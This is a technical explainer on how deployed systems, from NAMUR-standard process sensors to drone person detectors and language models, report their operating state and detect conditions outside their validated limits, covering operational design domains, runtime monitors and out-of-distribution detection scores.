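# How deployed AI systems report their operating mode and signal that they are outside their validated limits

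## What a system reports about its own operating state

An AI system that passes its tests under one set of conditions will meet others once it is deployed. Fog covers a road, a hospital buys a new scanner, or an online service swaps one model for another. Engineers therefore build systems that report on their own state while they run. A report may show which settings are active, or warn that a part has broken or that conditions have moved away from those of the tests. It goes to the operator, the person or team responsible for the running system and able to intervene, such as a driver, a pilot, a clinician or an on-call engineer. The system producing the report may itself be faulty, so the operator has to judge how far to trust the report.

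This difficulty is older than AI. Refineries and chemical plants depend on many small instruments that measure pressure, temperature and flow, and their engineers needed a way for an instrument to signal its own failure over the same two wires that carry its reading.

### The live zero

A plant sensor often sends its reading as an electric current. The simplest scheme uses 0 milliamps (mA) for the bottom of the range and 20 mA for the top. As the sensor maker Baumer (2020) explains in a guideline on such interfaces, this "dead zero" has a flaw: a broken wire also gives 0 mA, so the control room cannot distinguish a pressure of zero from a cut cable. Most plants use a "live zero" instead, with 4 mA for the bottom of the range. On a sensor that covers 0 to 400 millibars, a pressure p produces a current of

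I = 4 + 16 × (p / 400) mA

The pressure sensor outputs 4 mA at zero pressure, 12 mA at 200 millibars and 20 mA at full pressure. It never outputs 0 mA for a pressure within its range, so if the current vanishes, the wire has broken or shorted to ground. The receiving equipment can detect this without a message from the sensor.

The scheme leaves currents below 4 mA and above 20 mA free for other uses. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, standardised these uses in a recommendation called NE 43. Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* describes the 2003 edition, in which a current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, and a current from 0 to 3.6 mA, or from 21.0 mA upwards, signals a fault. The narrow gaps between these bands are safety margins. According to Baumer, a device should not send currents that fall in the gaps, so that nobody can confuse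 a reading with a fault. The measurement band extends slightly past 4 and 20 mA so that the 400-millibar sensor can still report −5 or 412.5 millibars. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) announced a later edition, which mainly added a safety margin for the control systems that receive the signal and rules for how a device behaves while it starts up.

A dead wire produces a fault signal without any action by the sensor's electronics. The other faults on Baumer's list are a broken sensing element, a failed self-test, a level probe that has run dry, and a supply voltage that is too low. The electronics must detect these faults and drive the current into a fault band, which they can do only if enough of the device still works, so a faulty system may misreport its own state.

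If the fault limits are set too close to the normal signal range, a system can report a healthy instrument as faulty. Sensia's *Preventing False Trips in Legacy Trusted & AADvance Systems*, a vendor's case study, describes a petroleum complex in the Middle East whose safety system had for over ten years treated any current below 4.00 mA as a fault. During an upgrade, staff emptied a pressure line to remove some old switches, and the current from a healthy transmitter on that line dipped below the limit. As a precaution, they had forced the transmitter's value to a healthy one in the control software. But the input module ran its own diagnosis beneath that software, where the override had no effect, and marked the channel as bad. With the only other transmitter in bypass, the safety logic shut the plant down. Sensia's engineers moved the limits to 3.60 and 21.00 mA, and on their test rig a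 current of 3.79 mA then counted as healthy.

The live zero also misses some faults. In *Watchful eye* (2006), Gebhardt and Müller, two engineers at the equipment maker ABB, describe gauges that calculate flow from the pressure on either side of an orifice. Two thin lines carry the pressure to the gauge, and the process fluid sometimes clogs one of them. The reading then freezes at a plausible value instead of falling to zero, and operators often fail to notice for a long time. The live zero doesn't reveal the fault because the wire is intact, the electronics work, and the current can stay within the measurement band. ABB had to add a separate function to the gauge to detect it.

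### Four status signals

A single current can convey a reading or a fault, but little in between. Digital links allow finer distinctions, and a second NAMUR recommendation, NE 107, defines four status signals for sensors and actuators. Gebhardt and Müller described these signals shortly before the 2006 edition came out. In their account, each signal comes with advice on how far to trust the reading.

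| Signal | State of the device | What the reading is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The device or its peripherals have malfunctioned | Nothing: treat it as invalid |
| Function check | Someone is working on the device | Invalid for the time being |
| Out of specification | The device is running outside its specified range, or has detected a deviation | Possibly still useful, probably less accurate |
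| Maintenance required | The device works but will soon wear out or lose a function | Valid, at the specified accuracy |

The new scheme added the status "out of specification". Previously, an instrument running a degree or two above its permitted temperature had to signal a failure, and plant staff might replace a working device. Now the instrument signals "out of specification" for a slight excess and "failure" only for a large one.

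A device shows one signal at a time, and the edition that NAMUR announced in *NE 107 has been revised* (2017) ranked the signals by priority. NAMUR has since issued another edition, *Selbstüberwachung und Diagnose von Feldgeräten* (2025). Gebhardt and Müller thought the plant operator should see only the status signal with a definite instruction, while maintenance staff get the full diagnosis. They also report that users strongly prefer no diagnosis to a flood of doubtful error messages.

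### What changes with a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that someone wrote by hand. Consider one that sorts images into classes. It takes in an array of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and computes a score z for every class it knows. A last step, the softmax function, usually turns the scores into probabilities:

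p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Whatever the scores are, the resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one. A photograph of a dog, a frame of solid fog, a frame from a camera with its lens cap on and an array of random numbers all give a complete, well-formed set. A designer therefore cannot reserve a range of values to signal a fault. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) includes a picture in which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. The label has the same form as it would on a real bus.

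Detectors are arguably worse than classifiers in this respect. A pedestrian detector returns a list of the people it has found, and that list is empty both on an empty street and in fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian. This is another dead zero, because the same output can mean that nobody is there or that the detector cannot find anybody. A designer can add an "unknown" class, but that class is another learned output and can also be wrong.

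Ryan and McDermid explain that older safety engineering could rely on two safeguards when conditions went outside a system's limits. Engineers built physical components for a stated range of temperature or humidity, and a simple sensor could show when conditions left that range. A human operator also understood the surroundings in roughly the way the designers did, and could step in. Ryan and McDermid argue that neither safeguard works for a system built on machine learning. Any warning then has to come from something that engineers add to the model or place around it.

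Suppose a driverless shuttle uses a camera to detect pedestrians. Its *validated envelope* is the set of conditions under which tests have shown that it performs acceptably. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written statement of the conditions its makers designed it for. The term comes from the car industry, where the standard SAE J3016 includes weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic among those conditions. The shuttle's ODD might read "mapped roads, daylight, visibility of at least 150 metres". The *operating mode* is the system's current configuration, meaning which model, settings, sensors and fallbacks are active. A shuttle that loses its radar and continues at lower speed with only its camera has changed mode. A fallback is what the system does once it is judged outside its limits, such as stopping or handing over control. A *status report* is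 any signal from the system to its operator about its mode, health or distance from its limits. A *monitor* is a component that observes the system while it runs and accepts or flags its inputs, internal states or outputs.

An ODD is a written description, while a validated envelope rests on evidence, though people tend to use the terms interchangeably. If the shuttle's ODD allows light fog but nobody has tested it in fog, then on a misty morning it is inside its ODD and outside its envelope. Ryan and McDermid argue further that the conditions under which a model really works match neither the written ODD nor the designers' intuition, because the model works on arrays of numbers and people wrote the ODD in terms of what people find difficult. Fog and rain are hard for a human driver but may not be hard for the model in the same way. Their short position paper includes no experiment, and they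 are unsure whether anyone can map a model's real domain. The mislabelled street art does at least suggest that problems can arise without bad weather.

### Three kinds of trouble

A status report on the shuttle may have to reveal any of three things, and they call for different remedies.

The surroundings may have moved outside the system's validated limits. For example, when fog covers a vehicle's route, the camera still works properly and the model is unchanged, but the images contain less information than any used in the tests. The sensible response is to slow down, or stop and wait.

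A part may have failed. For example, water condenses inside the lens, a cable comes loose, or a fault in the image buffer keeps delivering the same frame, like the frozen pressure reading. The street is clear, so waiting will not help, and somebody has to repair the shuttle.

The model may also be wrong when both the surroundings and the hardware are in order. On a bright morning with a clean lens, it may mistake a mural for a bus or miss a pedestrian in an odd posture, and neither a visibility sensor nor a camera self-test will detect a problem. NE 107 has no signal for this case and hardly needs one for a device like a pressure gauge, which converts pressure into current by a known formula. When the gauge's reading is wrong, engineers can look for the cause in the device or the process around it, but they have no such formula to check a learned model's answers against.

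Software can find it hard to distinguish a fault in its own equipment from a change in its surroundings. Fog on the lens and fog in the street, for example, produce nearly the same image. Simple instruments have the same problem. Their "out of specification" status covers deviations in both the device and the process, so someone has to find out which occurred. An operator who receives only "image quality low" does not know whether to suspend the service or clean the lens.

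### From a limit to an action

Every warning that a system is outside its validated limits involves five steps. First, someone states the limit. The system then measures the quantity it refers to, and a monitor checks whether the measurement is outside the limit. The system shows the result to the operator. Finally, the operator or an automatic fallback acts.

The shuttle's limit is a minimum visibility of 150 metres. A roadside sensor measures visibility, or software estimates it from the contrast in the camera image, in which case a faulty camera also corrupts the estimate. The monitor might require the value to stay below 150 metres for two seconds before it flags anything. A message then appears on a screen in the control room, and the shuttle pulls over. Ryan and McDermid's list of open problems for learned systems includes how long, or how often, a system may leave its domain before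 the lapse matters.

A failure at any one step can make the others useless. At the petroleum complex, the equipment measured the current correctly, applied its rule correctly and acted at once, but the plant shut down unnecessarily because the stated limit was 4.00 mA when it should have been 3.60 mA. In the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a later step failed. As Ryan and McDermid recount it, the automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, lost the information about her path, and failed to warn the distracted safety driver, the only person who could have braked. The changing labels were a sign of trouble that software could in principle have measured.

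The steps also take time, and the tolerable delay depends on the hazard. The ABB monitoring software that Gebhardt and Müller describe typically scans its instruments every few minutes and alerts a maintenance engineer by text message. That is quick for a clogged pressure line but would be too slow for a shuttle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, which covers a kilometre in three minutes.

### Four outcomes of a decision

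At the third step the monitor either raises a flag or stays silent, and either response can be right or wrong. A flag is a *correct alarm* in thick fog, where the detector would miss people. It is a *false alarm* in thin mist, where the detector would have found everyone, and the shuttle stops unnecessarily. Silence in thick fog is a *missed detection*, and the shuttle keeps driving. Silence on a clear street, where the detector works well, is *correct silence*.

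The detector may still work in fog that lies outside the envelope. If the monitor flags that fog, the flag is a false alarm when judged by the detector's results, but correct when judged by the envelope, because the monitor did what its designers wanted. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate therefore needs to state which test they used.

Gebhardt and Müller give an example of one million checks for a particular fault, which is present in six cases. The check catches five and misses one, a sensitivity of 5/6, or about 83%. It also raises five false alarms among the 999,994 healthy cases. Five of the ten alarms are therefore false, so an operator who receives one has only an even chance that the fault is real, despite the check's high overall accuracy. Gebhardt and Müller conclude that it may be better to link such a symptom to "out of specification", so that someone checks the measuring point,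 than to "failure".

Silence in their example is very reliable, with one missed fault in 999,990 silent checks. That is mostly because the fault is rare, so silence would be less reliable on a foggy morning. Suppose a monitor with the same sensitivity makes 1,200 checks on the shuttle, and in half of them the fog is thick enough to defeat the detector. The monitor flags 500 of the 600 bad cases, misses 100, and stays silent in practically all of the 600 good ones. Of about 700 silences, 100 are wrong, or one in seven, and staff in the control room cannot tell which.

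## Writing operating limits that can be checked while the system runs

The shuttle's written domain, "mapped roads, daylight, visibility of at least 150 metres", is clear enough to a human reader, but software can check it only after an engineer has specified four things for each condition: a measurable quantity to represent it, the acceptable range, the sensor that supplies the value, and the response when that sensor supplies nothing. For daylight, the quantity could be the sun's height above the horizon, calculated from the time and the shuttle's position, or the reading of a light sensor on the roof. This choice determines what the monitor can detect. In a tunnel at noon, the light sensor would register darkness while the calculation still indicated daylight.

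Designers can easily forget to specify what happens when a sensor reading is missing. A comparison needs a number, so when a data feed fails, poorly written software uses a default of zero or the last value it received. Suppose the shuttle may drive at up to 20 kilometres an hour and its speed sensor fails. A default of zero is within the permitted range, so the monitor raises no alarm, which is the dead zero problem again. Each rule therefore needs a maximum age for its measurement and a third result, "unknown", alongside "inside" and "outside", for measurements that are missing or too old. Treating "unknown" as "outside" is the cautious choice, but a loose cable on a cheap sensor can then stop the whole service.

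### What the definitions require

As Ryan and McDermid quote it, the car industry's definition in SAE J3016 names types of conditions but doesn't require numbers.

In aviation, Issue 02 (2024) of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning goes further and describes operating conditions at two levels. The *operational domain* (OD) covers the whole system, such as an aircraft with its equipment. The *operational design domain* (ODD) covers the part that contains the learned model, and is more detailed because an aircraft-level description is too coarse to guide the choice of training data. EASA's ODD must list operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and must state where the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

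The distribution matters because a range doesn't show how few tests may have covered parts of it. If the shuttle was tested in visibilities from 150 metres to 10 kilometres, but nearly always above 5 kilometres, a week of steady 200-metre visibility would be within the range but unlike nearly all the tests.

EASA also lists what a system should monitor while it runs. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) quotes the relevant objectives. The designer should enable the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified ranges and distributions, its outputs stay within performance limits, and the model's outputs reach a specified level of confidence. The system should record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards, and should tell the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough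 for the user to correct them.

These objectives are guidance and are not yet binding. EASA published a successor draft, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to operations in which the human user may be absent, where a warning on a screen might reach nobody. A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, according to the summary EASA (2026) gave to a conference of aviation authorities in September.

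Developers still have to find the right parameters themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for offering only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the model. Testing that domain is also hard. EASA requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, 2026). With ten test values per parameter, four parameters give 10,000 combinations and ten parameters give ten billion.

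### A monitor for a landing air taxi

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built such a monitor and flew it. In their scenario, an air taxi approaches a landing pad and must not land while anyone is standing there. A small neural network, YOLOv7-tiny, draws a box around each person it finds in images from a downward-facing camera. For the flights, a six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people.

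The team defined one operating domain for the aircraft and a narrower one for the network. They based the limits on the available training data and engineering judgment.

| Condition | Aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Flight controller |
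| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Flight controller |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | Limits on image properties | The camera's own images |

Each limit controls something that affects the image. People shrink to a few pixels when the drone is high, speed blurs them, and tilt changes their outline. The zones restrict the background to plain airfield because trees, cars and houses would make detection harder.

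Even a simple variable, such as a drone's height above the ground, may have to be calculated. The satellite receiver gives height above a standard mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor looks up the terrain height at the drone's position on a stored map and subtracts it. An error in the map would shift the height used in every check over that spot, even if all the sensors worked correctly.

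The rules themselves are comparisons. For each new set of readings, the software tests whether

20 ≤ height ≤ 50, speed ≤ 10 and −10 ≤ angle ≤ 10

and whether the drone is inside its zone. For the zones the monitor has three outputs (inside, close to the border, outside), so the operator gets some notice before a violation. The published limits don't include a maximum age for a reading. A height stuck at zero would break its rule, but a speed or a camera angle stuck at zero would pass.

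This drone has no sensor that directly detects daylight or good weather, so the team used four numbers computed from each camera frame as proxies: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey values are, used in place of contrast) and the share of pixels on an edge. Haze, for instance, tends to lower saturation. The team set fixed limits on these numbers and also compared them with their distribution in the training images.

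A *safety switch* combines the results and treats the network's boxes as trustworthy only if every operating condition is in range and the image passes its checks. The ground operator sees the live picture with the boxes and the monitor's results drawn on it. In the proposed design, a warning light comes on whenever the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can still look at the picture and decide whether to abort.

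The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. They planned six of the flights to break at least one limit, for example at 80 metres, at 15 metres a second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The position checks correctly tracked the drone from zone to zone. A check on progress along the planned route also showed that the drone took too long to reach one waypoint and never came close enough to the last one.

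To test the limits, the team picked 587 images at random and marked the 684 people in them by hand. Across all these images, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its boxes were right. In the images that met the limits on height, speed and angle, it found 87%, and 96% of its boxes were right. The limits clearly separate easier images from harder ones. Even within them, though, the network missed about one mannequin in eight, and a monitor built on these rules would not flag those misses. The published comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how many usable detections the filter would discard.

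For the twelfth flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Height, speed, angle and location were all within limits, and the brightness, saturation and entropy of the blurred images looked much like those of clear ones. Only the edge values clearly differed, with a maximum of 0.01 with tape and a minimum of 0.1 without it. A limit between those values would have caught this fault, but only because someone had thought to measure edges. One kind of blur on one flight is weak evidence that the limit would catch other lens faults.

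The monitor had no connection to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test what should happen after a violation. The anticipated means of compliance in EASA's guidance is to cut off the model's output and let a conventional system or a person take over. Torens and colleagues ask whether the model may be re-enabled afterwards. If so, a drone hovering at 50 metres could switch it on and off every few seconds. Disabling it permanently after one violation would prevent this, but then a single gust could leave it off for the rest of the flight.

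### Bad combinations inside good ranges

The drone's rules test each variable separately, so they accept any combination of permitted values, including a height of 50 metres and a speed of 10 metres a second. At 50 metres, a person covers about a sixth of the pixels that they do at 20 metres. The network may work on small figures when the drone hovers and on blurred figures when it flies low, but still fail on figures that are both small and blurred.

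None of the flights tested that part of the ODD. Every flight that the team planned within the limits had a planned speed of 5 metres a second and a planned height between 20 and 40 metres. Part of the written ODD therefore lay outside the validated envelope, and a monitor that checks the ODD would not raise an alert there.

An engineer who knows about the interaction can write it down, for example by allowing 10 metres a second below 30 metres and 5 above. EASA's definition provides for such dependencies. They become harder to write down as the number of variables grows, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance when they depend on the weather.

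A common shortcut is to record the conditions of many acceptable runs and wrap them in a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it looks like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The hull also includes any region between the points where no runs were recorded. If the records contain slow flight near the ground and fast flight high up, the hull includes every combination of speed and altitude on the straight lines between them, whether or not anyone has flown there.

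### Deriving the limits from recorded conditions

Christensen and colleagues instead place a small hill of "affinity" on each recorded condition and let the hills overlap. Let x be the current condition, with one number per parameter, and let xᵢ be the i-th record. The affinity that this record lends to x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ)

where k runs over the parameters and σᵢₖ is the square of the hill's width in that direction. The value is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinities then combine into one:

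α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

For example, two records that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The monitor accepts the current condition if α(x) reaches a threshold.

The data also determine the width of each hill. A record with close neighbours gets a wide hill that fills the gaps between them, and an isolated record gets a narrow one, so a single odd reading adds little to the domain. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some acceptable records and choose a value that rejects at most an agreed share of them, such as 10%. If they also have records of conditions known to be unacceptable, the software shrinks the hills that contribute most at those points until the affinity there drops below a fixed maximum.

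The test used two experimental versions of a system that warns pilots of a collision with another aircraft, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal ones. Both versions were useful because their true domains were already known. The team built one domain from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and another from 385,925 for the horizontal one, then tested each on a million artificial states. Half of these states came from the whole parameter range and slightly beyond it, and the other half lay near recorded states.

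More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the true domain. With the threshold set for 10% rejections, however, it accepted only 59% of the states in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The 10% rate applies to states that resemble the records, and the records contain no states from large parts of the true domain. As a monitor, the method would be conservative but would often flag conditions that the written ODD allows.

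The new method was much better than the convex hull at excluding gaps in the data. The team removed a region from the vertical data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted states from that region. The hull accepted 54.7% of them and the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% when it was also given examples from the region marked as unacceptable.

Christensen and colleagues say that their domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the records include dangerous conditions that nobody marked as dangerous, the monitor will accept those conditions. They haven't tested how the method performs with wrongly marked records, or when operating conditions shift away from the recorded ones. A person still has to decide which parameters to record and which records count as acceptable.

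### Conditions without a sensor

A system can't check a limit on a condition it can't measure, however the limit is written. For example, a shuttle has no instrument that measures whether pedestrians are behaving as they did in the tests. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes one way around this: training a monitor to predict from a sequence of available observations whether the system is about to leave its domain. The monitor may give earlier warning than a fixed limit, but it is a learned component with limits of its own.

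A deeper objection to written limits is that developers mostly turn to machine learning because nobody could specify the domain properly, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. If an engineer could write down every way a person may appear in an aerial image, a hand-written program might be enough to detect people. Rules on height and speed are also subject to Ryan and McDermid's point that a written domain need not match the one in which the model actually works.

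I think the sensible reading is that such rules are worth having for what they do cover.

  The drone's height and speed come from instruments that don't depend on the network, so a confused network can't corrupt them.

### An envelope for a general-purpose language model

A general-purpose language model accepts text on almost any subject, so it has no obvious counterpart to limits such as height or visibility. Several properties of a request could still serve as operating limits, but some are much easier for software to check than others.

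Length is the simplest limit to check. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the *context length* is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Software can count tokens exactly and refuse a request that is too long. But the advertised maximum is the length the model accepts, which may exceed the length at which anyone has shown that it works well on a given task. This is another example of the gap between an ODD and a validated envelope.

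Tools are also easy to check. These are programs the model can call, such as a web search or a database query, and the software around the model keeps a list of the ones it has switched on. An operator could compare that list with the tested combinations. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult, since 20 optional tools allow more than a million.

Language is harder to check, because a program has to identify it from the text, and short or mixed messages can cause errors. Intended use is harder still, because a question about a fatal dose may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger, and no instrument measures which. These properties also interact. A model may handle long documents in English and short ones in Swahili, but fail on long ones in Swahili.

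Developers publish parts of such an envelope. Their documentation normally gives a maximum context length, and their reports on new models give benchmark scores. Operators can rarely turn those scores into limits, because an average doesn't show at what length, in which language or with which tools the results became unacceptable.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, doesn't yet offer a template for writing operating limits for large language models. It left these models out of Issue 02, to be covered in later editions, and in September 2026 it still listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI event. Its advice to other authorities includes two questions that apply to any such model: what are the boundaries of its intended domain, and what should nobody use it for?

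The company that deploys a model is often better placed than the developer to set operating limits that can be checked, because it can narrow the task. A hospital might use a model only to summarise discharge letters, in English, up to 3,000 words long, with no tools. The hospital can test that use thoroughly, and software can check the length and the tools exactly and the language fairly well. But a range check can't establish whether a text is a discharge letter of the kind the hospital tested.

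## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Where a range check can't help, as with the hospital's discharge letters, software can still measure how closely an input resembles the model's training data. Researchers call inputs that resemble it *in-distribution* (ID), and they call the task of detecting those that don't *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*. This approach is appealing because nobody has to list in advance what might go wrong. In principle, one monitor could flag fog, tape on the lens and a horse in the road.

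Such a detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score s(x) turns an input x into a number, with higher values for more familiar inputs, and the monitor applies the rule

accept x if s(x) ≥ τ, otherwise flag it.

Developers commonly set τ using familiar examples held back from training, as Christensen and colleagues did for their affinity threshold, and choose the value that lets 95% of those examples pass. With 1,000 images, τ is the 51st lowest score, which rejects 50 images and accepts 950. This method requires no foreign images, but developers can't tell from it how many foreign images will pass.

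### Changed appearance and new content

In a *covariate shift*, familiar content looks different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, defines the term as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the correct label for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. One example is using a camera model at night after training it on daytime images. The shuttle in fog is another, because fog changes how a pedestrian looks but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

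In a *semantic shift*, the content itself is new. A horse on the road is a semantic shift for a model that knows only people and vehicles, even if the image is clear. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it.

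Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns new content. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) explain in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that flagging changed appearance is controversial, because a robust system should handle many such inputs and the flags would be false alarms. But a shuttle operator may care more about a change in appearance, such as fog, than about new content, such as horses. A detector's good results on new content are only indirect evidence that it will notice fog.

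### Four scores and the reasoning behind them

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017):

s(x) = maxᵢ p(class i)

A classifier usually spreads its probability more evenly over the classes when an image is unfamiliar. A score based on this spread adds almost no computation, because the network calculates these probabilities anyway.

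But the softmax function discards some information. It depends only on the differences between the class scores, or *logits*, and not on their overall level. Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which keeps the level:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the logit for class j. A lower energy means a more familiar input, so the detector uses s(x) = −E(x). Consider two images that produce these logits in a network with three classes:

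| Image | Logits | Top softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | −8.00 |
| B | 4, −2, −3 | 0.997 | −4.00 |

Each logit for B is 4 lower than the corresponding logit for A. In the softmax formula, this multiplies the numerator and denominator by e⁻⁴, which cancels, so both inputs get the same probabilities. B's energy, however, is 4 higher than A's, so a detector that accepts energies of −6 or below would accept A and flag B.

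B may not actually be the less familiar image. The argument for energy is that a familiar image contains more of the features the network learned to detect, which raises the logits. But the usual training objective for classifiers depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't require the overall level of the logits to reflect familiarity. The level helps identify unfamiliar images in some networks but is misleading in others.

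The other two scores examine the network's *features*, the list of numbers φ(x) that it computes just before the logits. Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), used the *Mahalanobis distance*. For each class c, the developers calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of its training images. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary around those means and how they vary together. The distance (strictly, its square) from an input to class c is

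d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is minus the distance to the nearest class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ converts each deviation into units of normal variation. Suppose there are two unrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a class mean at (0, 0). An image at (3, 0) has a distance of 9/4 = 2.25. An image at (0, 2) lies closer to the mean in the ordinary sense, but its distance is 4/0.25 = 16, because the second feature hardly ever varies that much.

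This method assumes that each class forms a single cloud of the same shape. If a class of pedestrians forms two clouds, one for people seen from the front and one for people seen from the side, its mean may lie in the empty space between them, and an input there would look perfectly typical. Sun and colleagues avoided the assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They scaled every feature vector to unit length and took the distance to the k-th closest training example:

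s(x) = −‖φ(x) − φ₍ₖ₎‖

where φ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector. An input in the gap is now far from every example. With k greater than 1, one odd or mislabelled training image can't make its surroundings look familiar. In return, the monitor must store the training features and search through them for each input.

Newer methods mostly refine these ideas. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) argues that a network's last features alone can miss a shift, because they specialise in the network's task while earlier layers retain more about texture and other detail. Its method, PRISM, joins features from several depths into one vector and finds the 512 directions in which familiar data vary most. For each input, it then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the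 vector outside them.

### Measuring a detector

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) measures how well a score ranks images, without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 50%. For ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and OOD scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the ID image scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

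The other common measure, FPR@95, does fix a threshold. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, define it as the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but a "positive" here is an accepted image, so the false positives are missed detections, not false alarms. The false alarms are among the 5% of ID images that the detector rejects. Hodge and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags.

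The confusion may also affect published results. Krumpl and colleagues and *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) both tested maximum softmax probability on a Swin-T network with the same five OOD datasets. Their AUROC values agree to two decimal places on every dataset, but the 95% measure for the NINCO dataset is 71.07% in the first paper and 61.21% in the second. Swapping which class counts as positive would change the 95% measure but not AUROC, though a different evaluation procedure could also explain the gap.

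### Results for near and far inputs

OpenOOD is a standard collection of datasets and test rules for comparing detectors. It divides unfamiliar images into *near-OOD*, which resemble the familiar classes in meaning or appearance, and *far-OOD*, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). Its largest test uses ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data.

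Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 methods, including their own, on this test. They added an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-50, a common network, averaged over two near, three far and two extreme datasets.

| Score | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.5% | 81.5% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 51.4% | 19.3% |
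| Mahalanobis distance | 76.5% | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, unit-length features | 80.9% | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 70.6% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| PRISM | 76.1% | 94.3% | 99.5% |

The energy score, which clearly separated images A and B, is close to guessing on near and far images and much worse than guessing on extreme ones. It usually rates a handwritten digit as more familiar than a real photograph from the classes the network knows. Energy did better on a smaller ResNet-18 with 100 classes of tiny images, where it reached 81.0%, compared with 78.6% for softmax, averaged over all the foreign datasets. An operator therefore can't assume a score will work on their network just because it worked on another.

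Distance scores can detect unfamiliar inputs better than maximum softmax probability does, but none is best on every test. On video from keyhole surgery, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 40.0%, the Mahalanobis distance 73.7% and PRISM 92.6%. PRISM also had the highest average across the natural, medical and industrial tests, at 93.9%, though its developers ran the comparison.

A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many foreign images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a stronger image classifier, on 14 existing OOD datasets and chose the best of 21 detectors for each dataset after seeing the results. The share of foreign images missed ranged from 1.2% for a set of plants to 48.2% for the hardest set. An operator should expect worse results, because they can't choose a detector this way without knowing which foreign images will arrive.

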